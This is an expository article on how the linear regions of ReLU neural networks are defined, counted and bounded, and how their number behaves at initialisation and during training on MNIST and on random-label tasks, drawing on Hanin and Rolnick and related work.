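# How the Linear Regions of Neural Networks Change During Training, and What Shapes Them

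## Linear regions and the ways of measuring them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and returns one or more numbers. Training changes the adjustable numbers in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The most common kind of neuron is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise.

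A ReLU network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. The patch of input space under each piece is called a linear region. Within a region the network is a linear function (plus a constant), and its slope changes only at the boundaries between regions. More regions allow a more complicated function, so researchers used the number of regions to measure what a network can express. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, trace this practice to two 2014 papers, one by Pascanu and colleagues and one by Montúfar and colleagues.

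Training moves the boundaries between a network's linear regions. It is harder to say whether training also creates more boundaries, partly because "the number of regions" can mean several quantities that need not rise and fall together. The core experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and used small image classifiers, very often on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

### One hidden layer

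Each neuron z computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation z(x), and outputs ReLU(z(x) − b_z), where the bias b_z acts as a threshold. The neuron is off when z(x) is below b_z, on when z(x) is above it, and switches where the two are equal.

For example, a network might have one input x and three hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output), ReLU(x − 0.2), ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − 0.8), whose sum is the output. Below 0.2 all three neurons are off and the output is zero. From 0.2 to 0.5 one neuron is on and the output has slope 1. The slope is 2 from 0.5 to 0.8 and 3 above 0.8, so the function has four linear regions on the interval from 0 to 1.

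An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. Three neurons could form eight patterns, but only four occur here. For example, no input turns the second neuron on while the first is off.

A first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension n − 1, when there are n. Every neuron splits the space into two half-spaces, one where it is on and one where it is off. Fixing the whole activation pattern selects one half-space per neuron, and their overlap is a convex body with flat sides, which is a polytope if the inputs are bounded. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) used an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Describing one of its regions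 takes 4,640 inequalities, one for each of the 3,072 neurons and two for the upper and lower limits on each of the 784 pixel values.

How many pieces do m hyperplanes make in n dimensions? If they lie in general position (in the plane: no two lines parallel, no three through one point), geometry gives a fixed answer:

number of regions = C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

Here C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Three points on a line give 1 + 3 = 4 regions, as in the example. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this case in which the only missing pattern has every neuron off. When m is no larger than n, every pattern occurs and the sum is 2^m. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to m^n/n!. For 96 neurons in a plane, the exact sum is 4,657 and the approximation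 is 4,608.

The formula contains no weights or biases. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that any reasonable random draw of the parameters puts the hyperplanes in general position. The exceptions have measure zero, so a training run would have to land on one exactly. A generic network with one hidden layer therefore has the same total number of these regions before and after training, whatever the data or training procedure. Setting all biases to exactly zero, a common choice at the start of training, creates an exception by design because every hyperplane then passes through the origin. In two dimensions, for example, three lines through one point make six regions instead of seven.

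Training can change the number of regions in a bounded part of the input space without changing the total. Suppose a training step moves the third bias in the example from 0.8 to 1.1. The interval from 0 to 1 now holds three regions instead of four, because one boundary has moved outside it. The whole line still holds four, so whether an experimenter reports a loss of regions depends on where they count.

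Hanin and Rolnick prove that, in networks of any depth, multiplying every bias by the same positive constant c stretches the whole pattern of regions by a factor of c without changing the number of regions. Tripling the biases in the original example moves the boundaries to 0.6, 1.5 and 2.4, so there are two regions between 0 and 1 and still four in total.

### Deeper layers

A neuron in the second layer receives the outputs of the first layer, which already have kinks. Its pre-activation can therefore rise and fall as the input moves in one direction, and cross the bias more than once.

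Suppose we add one such neuron to the example. Let h1, h2 and h3 be the outputs of the three original neurons, with biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The new neuron has pre-activation h1 − 2·h2 + 2·h3 and bias 0.15, and its output is the output of the network. As x grows, the pre-activation rises from 0 at x = 0.2 to 0.3 at x = 0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 0.8, then rises again. It passes 0.15 at x = 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95, so the new neuron adds three boundaries and raises the number of activation patterns on the line from four to seven. By repeating this layer after layer, deep networks can in principle reach a number of regions exponential in their depth.

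It also means that training can change a deep network's total. If the new neuron's bias rises to 0.35, the hump at x = 0.5 no longer reaches that level, so the neuron switches only once, at x = 1.15, and the total on the whole line drops from seven to five.

In two dimensions, the same mechanism bends the line along which a second-layer neuron switches. Within one region of the first layer, every first-layer output is a linear function of the input, so the second-layer neuron's pre-activation is linear too and the neuron switches along a straight line. In the next region, where some first-layer neuron has switched, the line continues at a different angle. Huchette and colleagues give an example with two first-layer neurons, α and β, and a second-layer neuron γ. Calculated from their numbers, the line along which γ switches drops by about 2.6 units for each unit to the right where both α and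 β are on, and by about 1.3 where only β is on. The two parts meet at the point (1.81, 2.98), which lies on the boundary of α. Hanin and Rolnick prove in general that, outside a negligible set of parameters, a neuron's "bent hyperplane" can bend only where it meets the bent hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer.

If every first-layer neuron is off throughout a region, the second layer receives only zeros there, so no later neuron can divide the region. More generally, if only k neurons of some layer are on in a region, the input to the next layer varies in at most k dimensions there, which limits how finely later layers can divide the region.

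### Activation regions and linear regions

The last example shows the difference between activation regions and linear regions, which much of the literature treats as the same. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function, bounded by the places where the network's gradient (the slope, in one dimension) changes abruptly. These definitions come from Hanin and Rolnick, who show that activation regions are always convex but linear regions need not be. They also show that every linear region consists of one or more activation regions, so there are never more linear regions than activation regions.

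The four-neuron network has seven activation regions, with boundaries at 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.2 and 0.8 the second-layer neuron is off, so the first-layer neuron that switches there doesn't affect the output. The gradient jumps only at the other four points, so the network has five linear regions. The two counts differ mainly when a neuron switches but no chain of active neurons leads from it to the output. In the extreme case, a whole layer is off, and many activation regions merge into one linear region on which the output is constant.

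Kinks can also cancel. The neurons ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − x) both switch at 0.5, but the first minus the second is x − 0.5, a straight line. An output weight of exactly zero also removes a kink. Such coincidences require exact equalities among the weights, and Hanin and Rolnick prove that, outside a negligible set of parameters, two activation regions have different gradients as long as each has at least one active neuron in every layer. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) note in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that the chance of a whole layer being off shrinks exponentially with its width, and they ignore the difference between activation regions and linear regions. That seems fair for wide layers but is riskier for toy networks with a handful of neurons per layer.

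Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use in the literature, no two equivalent. Some papers count activation patterns, others count only the full-dimensional activation regions, and others define regions by the function alone but differ over whether a region must be convex or connected. The counts always fall in the same order, from activation patterns, the highest, to "affine regions", the lowest, which treat disconnected patches with the same linear function as one region. The four-neuron network has seven regions if we count activation patterns, five if we count connected pieces of the function, and four if we merge the two separate stretches where the output is zero. In a six-neuron network that Stargalla and colleagues draw, the counts range from seven to three.

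Recent papers do not all define "linear region" the same way. Huchette and colleagues define it by its activation pattern, and Joyce and Verschelde (2025) in effect do the same in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*. Published counts of "linear regions" are therefore often counts of activation regions. This rarely causes problems when following one network through training, provided the definition stays the same.

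### Counting regions exactly

Hanin and Rolnick count regions by adding the network's neurons one at a time. Their procedure keeps a list of regions and the linear function that each neuron added so far computes on each region. For each new neuron, it finds the regions that the neuron cuts by checking the sign of z(x) − b_z at each region's corners. Checking the corners is enough because a linear function on a convex polygon takes its highest and lowest values there. If two signs differ, the neuron's boundary passes through the region, and the procedure replaces the region with its two parts. Otherwise, the region stays whole.

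For the four-neuron network on the interval from 0 to 1, the list starts with one entry, the interval itself. The three first-layer neurons cut it at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The second-layer neuron's pre-activation minus bias is −0.15 at both ends of the stretch from 0 to 0.2, so the neuron makes no cut there. From 0.2 to 0.5 the value goes from −0.15 to 0.15, so the neuron cuts that stretch at 0.35. The value also changes sign on the remaining two stretches, which are cut at 0.65 and 0.95. The list ends with seven activation regions. This method finds every region, however small, whereas sampling points can miss small ones.

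Counting every region is difficult because the number of regions grows rapidly with the input dimension. A generic hidden layer of 192 neurons makes 193 regions on a line, 18,529 in a plane and about 1.2 million in three-dimensional space. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it makes 2^192, a number with 58 digits. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard.

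Exact computation is still feasible for small networks, and Joyce and Verschelde compute the boundaries of all regions for networks with two inputs and up to five hidden layers of five neurons each. Trying every on-off combination of 25 neurons would require checking more than 33 million cases, so they search the combinations as a tree to reduce the work.

For anything larger, experimenters count regions on a slice, which is a line or a plane through the input space. This gives the exact number of regions the slice meets but leaves out the rest. The count also depends on the slice's extent. In the paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions across an entire infinite plane through the origin and two training images. In a companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they plotted the regions inside a square around three training images. The plane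 gives a total count for that slice and the square gives a local one. The three-neuron example shows that training can change these two counts differently.

### Transitions, distances and sizes

A less computationally demanding way to probe a network is to move the input along a path and record each transition, meaning each time a neuron switches on or off. Novak and colleagues sampled about a million evenly spaced points on a closed path, noted the activation pattern at each, and added up the neurons whose state differed from one point to the next. They built the path from copies of a single image shifted sideways pixel by pixel, to keep it near real data.

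Sampling can miss narrow regions. Suppose two neighbouring sample points in the four-neuron network are at 0.3 and 0.7. Three switches lie between them, at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, but the second-layer neuron turns on and off again in that gap, so comparing the two patterns shows only one change. The count can also be too high, because a neuron with no route to the output adds a transition without changing the function. On a curved path, counting transitions can also count the same region more than once, because the path can leave a region and come back to it. A straight path can't return to a region it has left, because activation regions are convex.

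The choice of path can determine the result. Novak and colleagues used networks without biases, in which every activation region is a cone extending from the origin. A straight line through the origin would therefore meet at most two regions, however complicated the network.

Like any count, the number of transitions also doesn't reflect how much the slope changes. A boundary where the slope goes from 1 to 1.001 counts the same as one where it goes from 1 to −1. Novak and colleagues describe an alternative that adds up the sizes of the jumps in the gradient, which is closer to the ordinary idea of curvature, but they found that it required too much computation on a densely sampled path.

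A different approach starts from one input and asks how far away the nearest boundary is. Hanin and Rolnick's paper on complexity gives the formula:

distance to the nearest boundary = min over neurons z of |z(x) − b_z| / ||∇z(x)||

The numerator is how far the neuron's pre-activation is from its switching point, and ||∇z(x)|| is the most the pre-activation can change per unit of movement in the input. Their ratio is the distance at which that neuron would switch if no other neuron switched first. No other neuron switches before the one with the smallest ratio, so that ratio is the distance to the nearest boundary. In the three-neuron example, the input 0.6 lies 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 from the three boundaries, so the distance is 0.1.

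Strictly, the formula gives the distance to the edge of the activation region, because it takes the minimum over all neurons, including any that have no effect on the output at that point. The edge of the linear region may be further away. For example, at x = 0.25 in the four-neuron network, the nearest switch is 0.05 away, at 0.2, but the nearest jump in the gradient is 0.10 away, at 0.35. The distance also depends on a single neuron in a single direction, so a point can be very close to the edge of a very large region.

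The inradius of a region is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it, so it does not depend on where in the region the input lies. For example, the region from 0.2 to 0.5 has inradius 0.15 whether the input is 0.35 or 0.21. To compute the inradius, Zhang and Wu write the region as a list of inequalities, one per neuron plus the pixel limits, and use convex optimisation to find the point farthest from its nearest wall.

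The inradius measures how narrow a region is, and Zhang and Wu warn that a region with a small inradius need not be small. A rectangle 10 units long and 0.01 wide has an inradius of 0.005 and an area of 0.1, while a square of side 0.1 has ten times the inradius and a tenth of the area. Volume would measure size directly, but computing the volume of a polytope from its inequalities is also #P-hard.

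Region density is the number of regions or transitions per unit of length, area or volume. In higher dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick use a related measure, the amount of boundary per unit of volume. This amount is the number of boundary points on a line, the total length of the edges in a plane, or the area of the walls in space. It is easier to handle in proofs than the number of regions, and it limits how close a typical point can be to a boundary. However, the same amount of boundary can produce different numbers of regions. In a unit square, ten parallel lines running from side to side make 11 regions, while five horizontal and five vertical lines make 36, although the total length is 10 in both cases.

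Work on training also uses two other quantities, trajectory length and local complexity. Trajectory length is the length of the curve that a layer produces as the input moves along a given path. It depends on the size of the weights as well as on the regions. Doubling the weights and biases of the three example neurons doubles the length of the curve without moving any boundary. Local complexity measures how densely boundaries lie around a point, but its definition varies from paper to paper.

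## How many regions a network has before training

A network whose weights and biases are all zero has one linear region, because its output is the same everywhere. Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with N neurons can have at most 2^N activation regions. This limit is 16 for the four-neuron network in the last section, which had seven regions. For 96 neurons, the limit is a 29-digit number. Ordinary networks fall between one region and this limit, but the range is too wide to give a useful estimate.

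### The most regions a network can have

Folding takes a deep network a long way up the range. Consider a function built from two neurons:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Between 0 and 1, the graph of t is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Suppose t's output goes into a second copy of t. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises and falls once. It rises and falls again as x goes from 0.5 to 1 and the first copy's output returns to 0. The result has two teeth and four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles both numbers. Ten copies use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces, whereas one hidden layer of 20 neurons makes at most 21 pieces on a line.

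In 2015 Matus Telgarsky published a sawtooth network of this kind, with 2^r teeth from only 3r + 4 neurons for any whole number r. With r = 10, 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, the number of pieces fell drastically. The number of teeth doubles only if every stretch of the incoming zigzag crosses the next copy's switching point (0.5 in the tent example). After the noise, some stretches turn back before reaching it, so they gain no new fold and later copies have fewer folds to double.

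Similar constructions exist for networks with several inputs. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates the best-known one, by Montúfar and colleagues (2014). In that construction, the number of regions grows as a power of the width and exponentially with the depth.

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* that no construction can do much better. A ReLU network with n inputs and L hidden layers of width k has at most O(k^(nL)) activation regions, whatever its weights. Their proof bounds the number of regions layer by layer. The k hyperplanes of the first layer make at most C(k,0) + … + C(k,n) regions, which is of order k^n. Inside each of these regions, the second layer's pre-activations are linear, so its neurons also switch along at most k hyperplanes and cut the region into at most that many parts. The same argument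 applies to every later layer, so each layer multiplies the bound by a factor of order k^n, which gives k^(nL) after L layers.

With two inputs and 96 neurons, this argument gives an upper limit of 4,657 regions for one hidden layer, about 1.4 million for two layers of 48, and about 148 million for three layers of 32. A network gets close to these limits only if its weights and biases fit together very precisely.

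### The average number on a line

Training usually starts from random weights rather than a hand-built sawtooth. The usual scheme, He initialisation, draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs the neuron receives.

To find the average number of regions in a random network, it is enough to look at one neuron on one very short stretch of a line. When the input moves from x to x + dx, the neuron's pre-activation moves from z(x) to about z(x) + z'(x)dx. It covers a range of heights of width |z'(x)|dx, and the neuron switches on this stretch exactly when its bias lies in that range. If the bias has probability density ρ_b, the chance of a switch is |z'(x)| ρ_b(z(x)) dx. Averaging over the weights and adding up the neurons gives the one-dimensional case of a theorem by Hanin and Rolnick:

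expected density of breakpoints at x = sum over neurons z of E[ |z'(x)| · ρ_b(z(x)) ]

A breakpoint is a point where the slope of the output jumps. A neuron is included in the average only when it can affect the output at x. The expected number of regions in an interval is the integral of the breakpoint density over that interval, plus one.

The factor |z'(x)| is the steepness of the pre-activation. A steeper pre-activation covers a wider range of values per unit of input, so it is more likely to cross the bias. The factor ρ_b(z(x)) measures how likely the bias is to be near z(x). It is the density of the bias given all the other parameters, so the formula also covers networks whose weights and biases depend on one another.

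As in the last section, a neuron can affect the output only through a chain of switched-on neurons. This restriction hardly matters at initialisation when layers are 32 neurons wide. Each neuron is on with probability one half, so such a layer is entirely off at a given input in only about one in four billion random initialisations.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has z(x) = 2x and a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Its density of breakpoints is 2 for x between 0 and 0.5 and zero elsewhere, which gives one breakpoint on average. Doubling the weight, so that z(x) = 4x, doubles the density to 4 but halves the length of the interval to 0.25, so the average is still one breakpoint.

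The formula also explains why random layers don't multiply the number of regions as the tents do. A neuron deep in the network might have a pre-activation that zigzags between x = 0 and x = 1 in 100 straight stretches, each with slope +1 or −1. Every stretch is 0.01 long, so the graph stays within a band of height 0.01. If the band lies between 0 and 1, a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in it, and the neuron then switches 100 times. The average is one switch, the same as for a straight line with slope 1. Extra kinks raise the average only if the slopes grow too. In the tent network, the slope doubles with every copy and reaches 1,024 after ten. Each copy also has a neuron that switches exactly at the middle of the range, a level that every stretch of the zigzag crosses.

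He initialisation prevents this growth. About half the neurons in a layer are off at any given input, which would halve the squared gradient from one layer to the next, but the factor of 2 in the weight variance, 2/fan-in, compensates. The average squared length of a pre-activation's gradient is then 2 in every layer. Deep neurons therefore contribute about as many breakpoints as shallow ones, and the number of regions on a fixed stretch of line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the network's depth.

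This guarantee weakens for very deep, narrow networks. The upper bound that Hanin and Rolnick prove on the gradients grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. This sum is about 0.09 for three layers of 32 neurons and 10 for a hundred layers of 10 neurons.

Measurements on ordinary networks fit the theory. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image for several MNIST networks. Before training, the count was very close to each network's number of neurons. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) plots two randomly initialised networks, one shallow and one deep, which have 114 and 110 pieces. The graphs don't clearly show which network is deep.

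The theorem covers bounded stretches of a line, and Hanin and Rolnick left the total on the whole line as a conjecture. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved it for networks with one input, He-initialised weights and random nonzero biases. As the layers become wider at a fixed depth, the expected number of breakpoints on the whole line approaches one per neuron. They also found where the breakpoints lie. For a neuron in layer ℓ of a very wide network, with biases of standard deviation σ_b, the expected density at x is

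(1/π) · √(2ℓ) σ_b / (2x² + ℓσ_b²)

Kogan and colleagues' proof compares each neuron at two nearby inputs. In a very wide network, the two values of the pre-activation minus the bias are jointly Gaussian. If their correlation is cos θ, they have opposite signs with probability θ/π. The proof calculates θ layer by layer and adds up these probabilities along the line.

At x = 0, the general formula gives the same answer as the formula of Kogan and colleagues. The slope z'(0) has variance 2 in every layer, so its average size is 2/√π. The pre-activation minus the bias has variance ℓσ_b², so the average bias density at the height of the pre-activation is 1/(σ_b√(2πℓ)). Multiplying the two gives √2/(πσ_b√ℓ).

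The breakpoints of deeper neurons are more spread out, so the density at the origin falls with depth while the total number of breakpoints per neuron stays at one. About 61% of the breakpoints from first-layer neurons lie within σ_b of the origin, against 30% for neurons in the eighth layer. An experimenter who counted regions only near the origin would conclude that depth reduces their number, even though depth makes no difference to the count over the whole line.

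### Planes and higher dimensions

With more than one input, the length of the gradient, ||∇z(x)||, replaces |z'(x)|, and the formula gives the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume. That amount also grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick deduce that the average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons.

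Counting regions takes another step. In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound for a cube in the space of n inputs, provided the network has at least n neurons:

expected activation regions per unit of volume ≤ (T · neurons)^n / n!

The proof bounds the number of regions by counting their corners. Within the cube, every activation region is a bounded convex polytope, so it has at least one corner. A corner in the interior of the cube is a point where n neurons switch at once, and at most 2^n regions can meet there. There are C(N,n), or roughly N^n/n!, ways to choose n of the N neurons, and each choice produces a limited number of corners per unit of volume on average. Corners on the faces of the cube involve fewer neurons and need a separate count, but they don't change the form of the bound.

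The constant T depends on how the parameters are distributed, and the theorem has four conditions:

- The weights have a continuous distribution.
- Any set of biases has a continuous distribution, even when all the other parameters are known.
- The moments of the gradient's length, E||∇z(x)||^m, stay below C^m for one constant C that works for every neuron, every input and every m.
- The biases don't cluster too tightly around any value: the joint density of any k of them, given the other parameters, stays below a constant to the power k.

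The network also cannot share weights between connections, which rules out convolutional networks, and the cube must exceed a certain minimum size. Ordinary random initialisation with nonzero biases meets the conditions, but the limits on gradients and biases are not guaranteed to hold once training starts.

The bound can be loose because T has to allow for the peak density of the biases everywhere, including far from the origin, where boundaries may be sparse. Hanin and Rolnick drew their biases with a standard deviation of 0.001, which gives a peak density of about 400. The theorem doesn't apply to biases of exactly zero, which have no finite density, but a separate result shows that setting every bias to zero never increases the total number of activation regions.

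For 96 neurons and two inputs, ignoring T, the expression gives 4,608, close to the exact total of 4,657 for one hidden layer. The theorem doesn't give the total for three layers of 32, because it covers only bounded cubes and leaves T unspecified. Hanin and Rolnick argue heuristically that this total should be about the same as for one hidden layer. Within each region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are straight lines, and the gradients that set their directions have the same spread at every depth under He initialisation. If the lines are also nearly independent, a neuron adds about as many regions in the third layer as in the first.

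Their experiments support this. Networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons started with about 4,608 regions, some 32,000 times fewer than the 148 million the layer-by-layer bound allows. Depth may still affect how much the total varies between random draws, since only networks with one hidden layer have the same total in every draw. Hanin and Rolnick believe it does, but they don't prove it.

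### Curvature in random networks

An earlier paper seems to suggest the opposite. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) found that random networks can compute functions whose curvature grows exponentially with depth.

They give the weights a variance of σ_w²/fan-in and the biases a variance of σ_b², and they let the layers become very wide. Then they follow two nearby inputs through the network. From one layer to the next, the squared distance between the two changes on average by a stretch factor:

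χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ'(√q · g)²]

Here φ is the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, and φ' is its slope. The variable g is a standard Gaussian, and q is the average squared input to a neuron, which typically settles to a constant within about four layers. Poole and colleagues call a network ordered if χ₁ is below 1, so that nearby inputs move together as they pass through the layers, and chaotic if χ₁ is above 1, so that nearby inputs move apart. The order-to-chaos boundary is the set of σ_w and σ_b pairs for which χ₁ equals 1.

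To see what chaos does to a shape, Poole and colleagues send a circle of inputs through the network. Simple magnification would make the circle longer and flatter. At ten times the radius it has a tenth of the curvature, and a trip around it still turns through 360 degrees. In a chaotic network with a curved activation function, each layer also adds new bends. The squared curvature κ² changes from one layer to the next according to

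new κ² = 3χ₂/χ₁² + old κ²/χ₁

where χ₂ is the same average as χ₁ with the second derivative φ'' in place of φ'. The last term is the flattening, and the term with χ₂ is the new bending. The curvature settles at a constant while the length keeps growing, so the total amount of turning grows exponentially with depth.

They also place a linear classifier on the last layer and trace its decision boundary (the inputs at which its answer changes) back to the input space. In their simulations, some of the boundary's curvatures grow exponentially with depth. Adding width has a much weaker effect. In a network with one hidden layer and a bounded activation function, the length of the circle's image, adjusted for the number of neurons, can grow no faster than the square root of the width.

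All of this is compatible with the linear count. The simulations use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, mostly with layers of 1,000 neurons, σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3. A tanh network has no flat pieces, so it has no linear regions to count. Setting σ_w = 4 also makes the weights large, with a variance of 16/fan-in, eight times that of He initialisation.

For ReLU, the slope φ' is 1 for half of all Gaussian inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. The standard He initialisation sets σ_w² = 2, which gives χ₁ = 1. This puts the network on the boundary between order and chaos, where squared distances between nearby inputs stay the same on average.

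The curvature formula doesn't apply to ReLU, because ReLU's second derivative is zero away from the kink and undefined at it. When a straight line of inputs passes through a ReLU network, its image bends only where the line crosses a region boundary, and each bend is at most 180 degrees. So if the average number of crossings grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the average total turning can't grow any faster.

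Larger weights seem to have little effect on a ReLU network's total number of regions, even though they would push the network into the chaotic phase. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every weight by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases of layer k by c^k. They conjecture that this leaves the total about the same, and their counts for networks with two inputs depended only weakly on the weight scale. For one input and very wide layers, repeating the calculation of Kogan and colleagues with a different bias variance in each layer still gives one breakpoint per neuron, so the total again stays the same. Larger weights move the breakpoints towards the origin, which increases the count near the origin but not the total.

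Poole and colleagues didn't train any network, so their results are evidence only about initialisation. They used an optimiser only to find inputs on a decision boundary, and they used linear regression to test which functions they could read off the outputs of a random network. Later papers also cite their work for how regions change during training, including Hanin and Rolnick in their review of related work.

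### Trajectory length and transitions

Raghu and colleagues wrote a companion paper about activation functions made of straight pieces. Instead of curvature they study trajectory length, and they prove a lower bound on how much a random ReLU network lengthens a curved path on average. In the published version, L layers of width k multiply the length by at least a factor of order

(σ_w√k / √(k + 1))^L

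At the standard initialisation, with σ_w = √2, this lower bound grows by a factor of about 1.4 per layer for wide layers, or about 32 after ten layers. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the last step of the proof omitted a 2 from the denominator, and the original authors confirmed the error. With the 2 restored, the factor is about 0.7 per layer, or 0.03 after ten layers, so the bound no longer implies any growth.

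Hanin and colleagues then calculated the average itself. For He initialisation, with n_in inputs and n_out outputs,

average length of the image / length of the path ≈ C · √(n_out/n_in) · exp(−(5/8) · sum of 1/width over the hidden layers)

where C is a constant close to 1 that depends only on the number of outputs. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the exponential factor is about 0.94 for ten hidden layers of 100 neurons and 0.54 for ten layers of 10. The average length therefore shrinks slightly with depth, and it shrinks faster in narrow networks. Hanin and colleagues checked the formula on networks with five inputs and five outputs, using 500 random draws for each architecture, and the measured averages followed it closely.

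The length does not grow exponentially with depth because the layers of a random network are independent. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, but the directions that one layer stretches most have no tendency to line up with those that the next layer stretches most. If they did line up, the stretching would compound exponentially. The average stretch per layer is also close to 1.

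Larger weights do make the length grow exponentially with depth. If the standard deviation of the weights is c times the He value, the average length is multiplied by c^L. For a ReLU network, this growth needn't involve any new regions. Multiplying every weight by c and the biases of layer k by c^k lengthens the curve without moving any boundary, as with the doubled weights and biases in the last section.

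Raghu and colleagues do prove that the number of transitions can grow exponentially with depth, but for a different activation function, hard-tanh, which copies its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. They assume weights so large that nearly every neuron sits on one of the flat parts and jumps quickly from one to the other. Each jump makes any given neuron in the next layer jump with a probability of order 1/√k. The next layer has k neurons, so each jump causes about √k more, and the number of transitions multiplies by about √k at every layer.

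This fits the breakpoint formula, which holds for any piecewise linear activation function. In these hard-tanh networks the pre-activations become steeper from layer to layer, so the factor |z'(x)| grows with depth and the density of breakpoints can grow with it. The pre-activations of He-initialised ReLU networks do not steepen in this way. Raghu and colleagues noted that a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, built to classify CIFAR-10 images, did not start in the regime of exponential growth, although training later moved it into that regime.

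## How the number of regions changes during training

A random network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons starts with about 4,608 regions, and the upper limit is 32,000 times that number. In published counts on small networks, the number typically stays within a factor of about four of its starting value during training, although it sometimes falls to a few percent of it.

### Counts on MNIST

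In their paper on complexity, Hanin and Rolnick followed fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, through 20 epochs (passes through the training examples) of training on MNIST. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate (overall step size) of 0.001. Each network reached a test accuracy between 95 and 98%. They trained each architecture six times and in each run counted regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image.

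Every network began with about one region per neuron, as the theory of random networks predicts. The number fell slightly early in training and then rebounded, never moving far from its starting value. Separate runs gave similar results.

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick repeated the experiment in planes. They trained each architecture ten times and counted regions in five planes per run, each through the origin and two training images. The counts started at about half the square of the number of neurons, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20, and again dipped slightly and rebounded.

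The dip must come from neurons in later layers, which switched fewer times across the plane and then more times again. Boundaries leaving the counted area can't have caused it, because the lines and planes where the experimenters counted regions extend to infinity. The first layer can't have caused it either, because a generic first layer makes a fixed total number of regions.

### Tasks that should need more regions

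MNIST is an easy task, and a network that can already fit it gains little from extra regions. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks to memorise arbitrary labels for many nearby points. More regions should help with this, because the network's function has to rise and fall often.

The first experiment trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST after replacing a fraction of the labels with random ones, with 40 runs for each fraction. Before training, a line through the input space should cross about 96 regions of such a network. Networks that had to memorise more random labels ended with only slightly more regions.

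They then trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs on random points in the plane instead of images, each with a random label of 0 or 1. The region counts started near the predicted 4,608 and rose during training. The increase was larger when there was more to memorise, up to the point where the task became so hard that the network essentially failed to learn.

Poorly chosen settings could have kept the number of regions low, so Hanin and Rolnick varied them on a task with 5,000 random points. No learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the starting count. The rate they used elsewhere, 0.001, gave the most regions, and learning failed at 0.01. Changing the scale of the initial weights had little effect on the count before or during training. Among networks with the same accuracy, those that started with larger weights had more regions, but a badly chosen scale kept networks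 from reaching high accuracy.

Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, repeated some of this work with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Along lines they found the same result as Hanin and Rolnick, with counts close to the number of neurons throughout 100 epochs. With two-dimensional data the changes were larger. They trained the network with layers of 32 on random points with random labels, for as long as 50,000 epochs:

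| Random points | Regions at start | Epoch 10 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 | End ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 925 | 1,749 | 2,455 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 977 | 2,771 | 4,212 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 992 | 2,195 | 3,138 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 791 | 1,324 | 1,953 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 834 | 143 | 605 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 873 | 80 | 35 | 0.03 |

All six counts were 14 to 31% lower at epoch 10 than at the start. The count grew most with 500 points, peaking at 4,377 in epoch 30,000. This is slightly fewer than the 4,657 regions that one hidden layer of 96 neurons makes in a plane.

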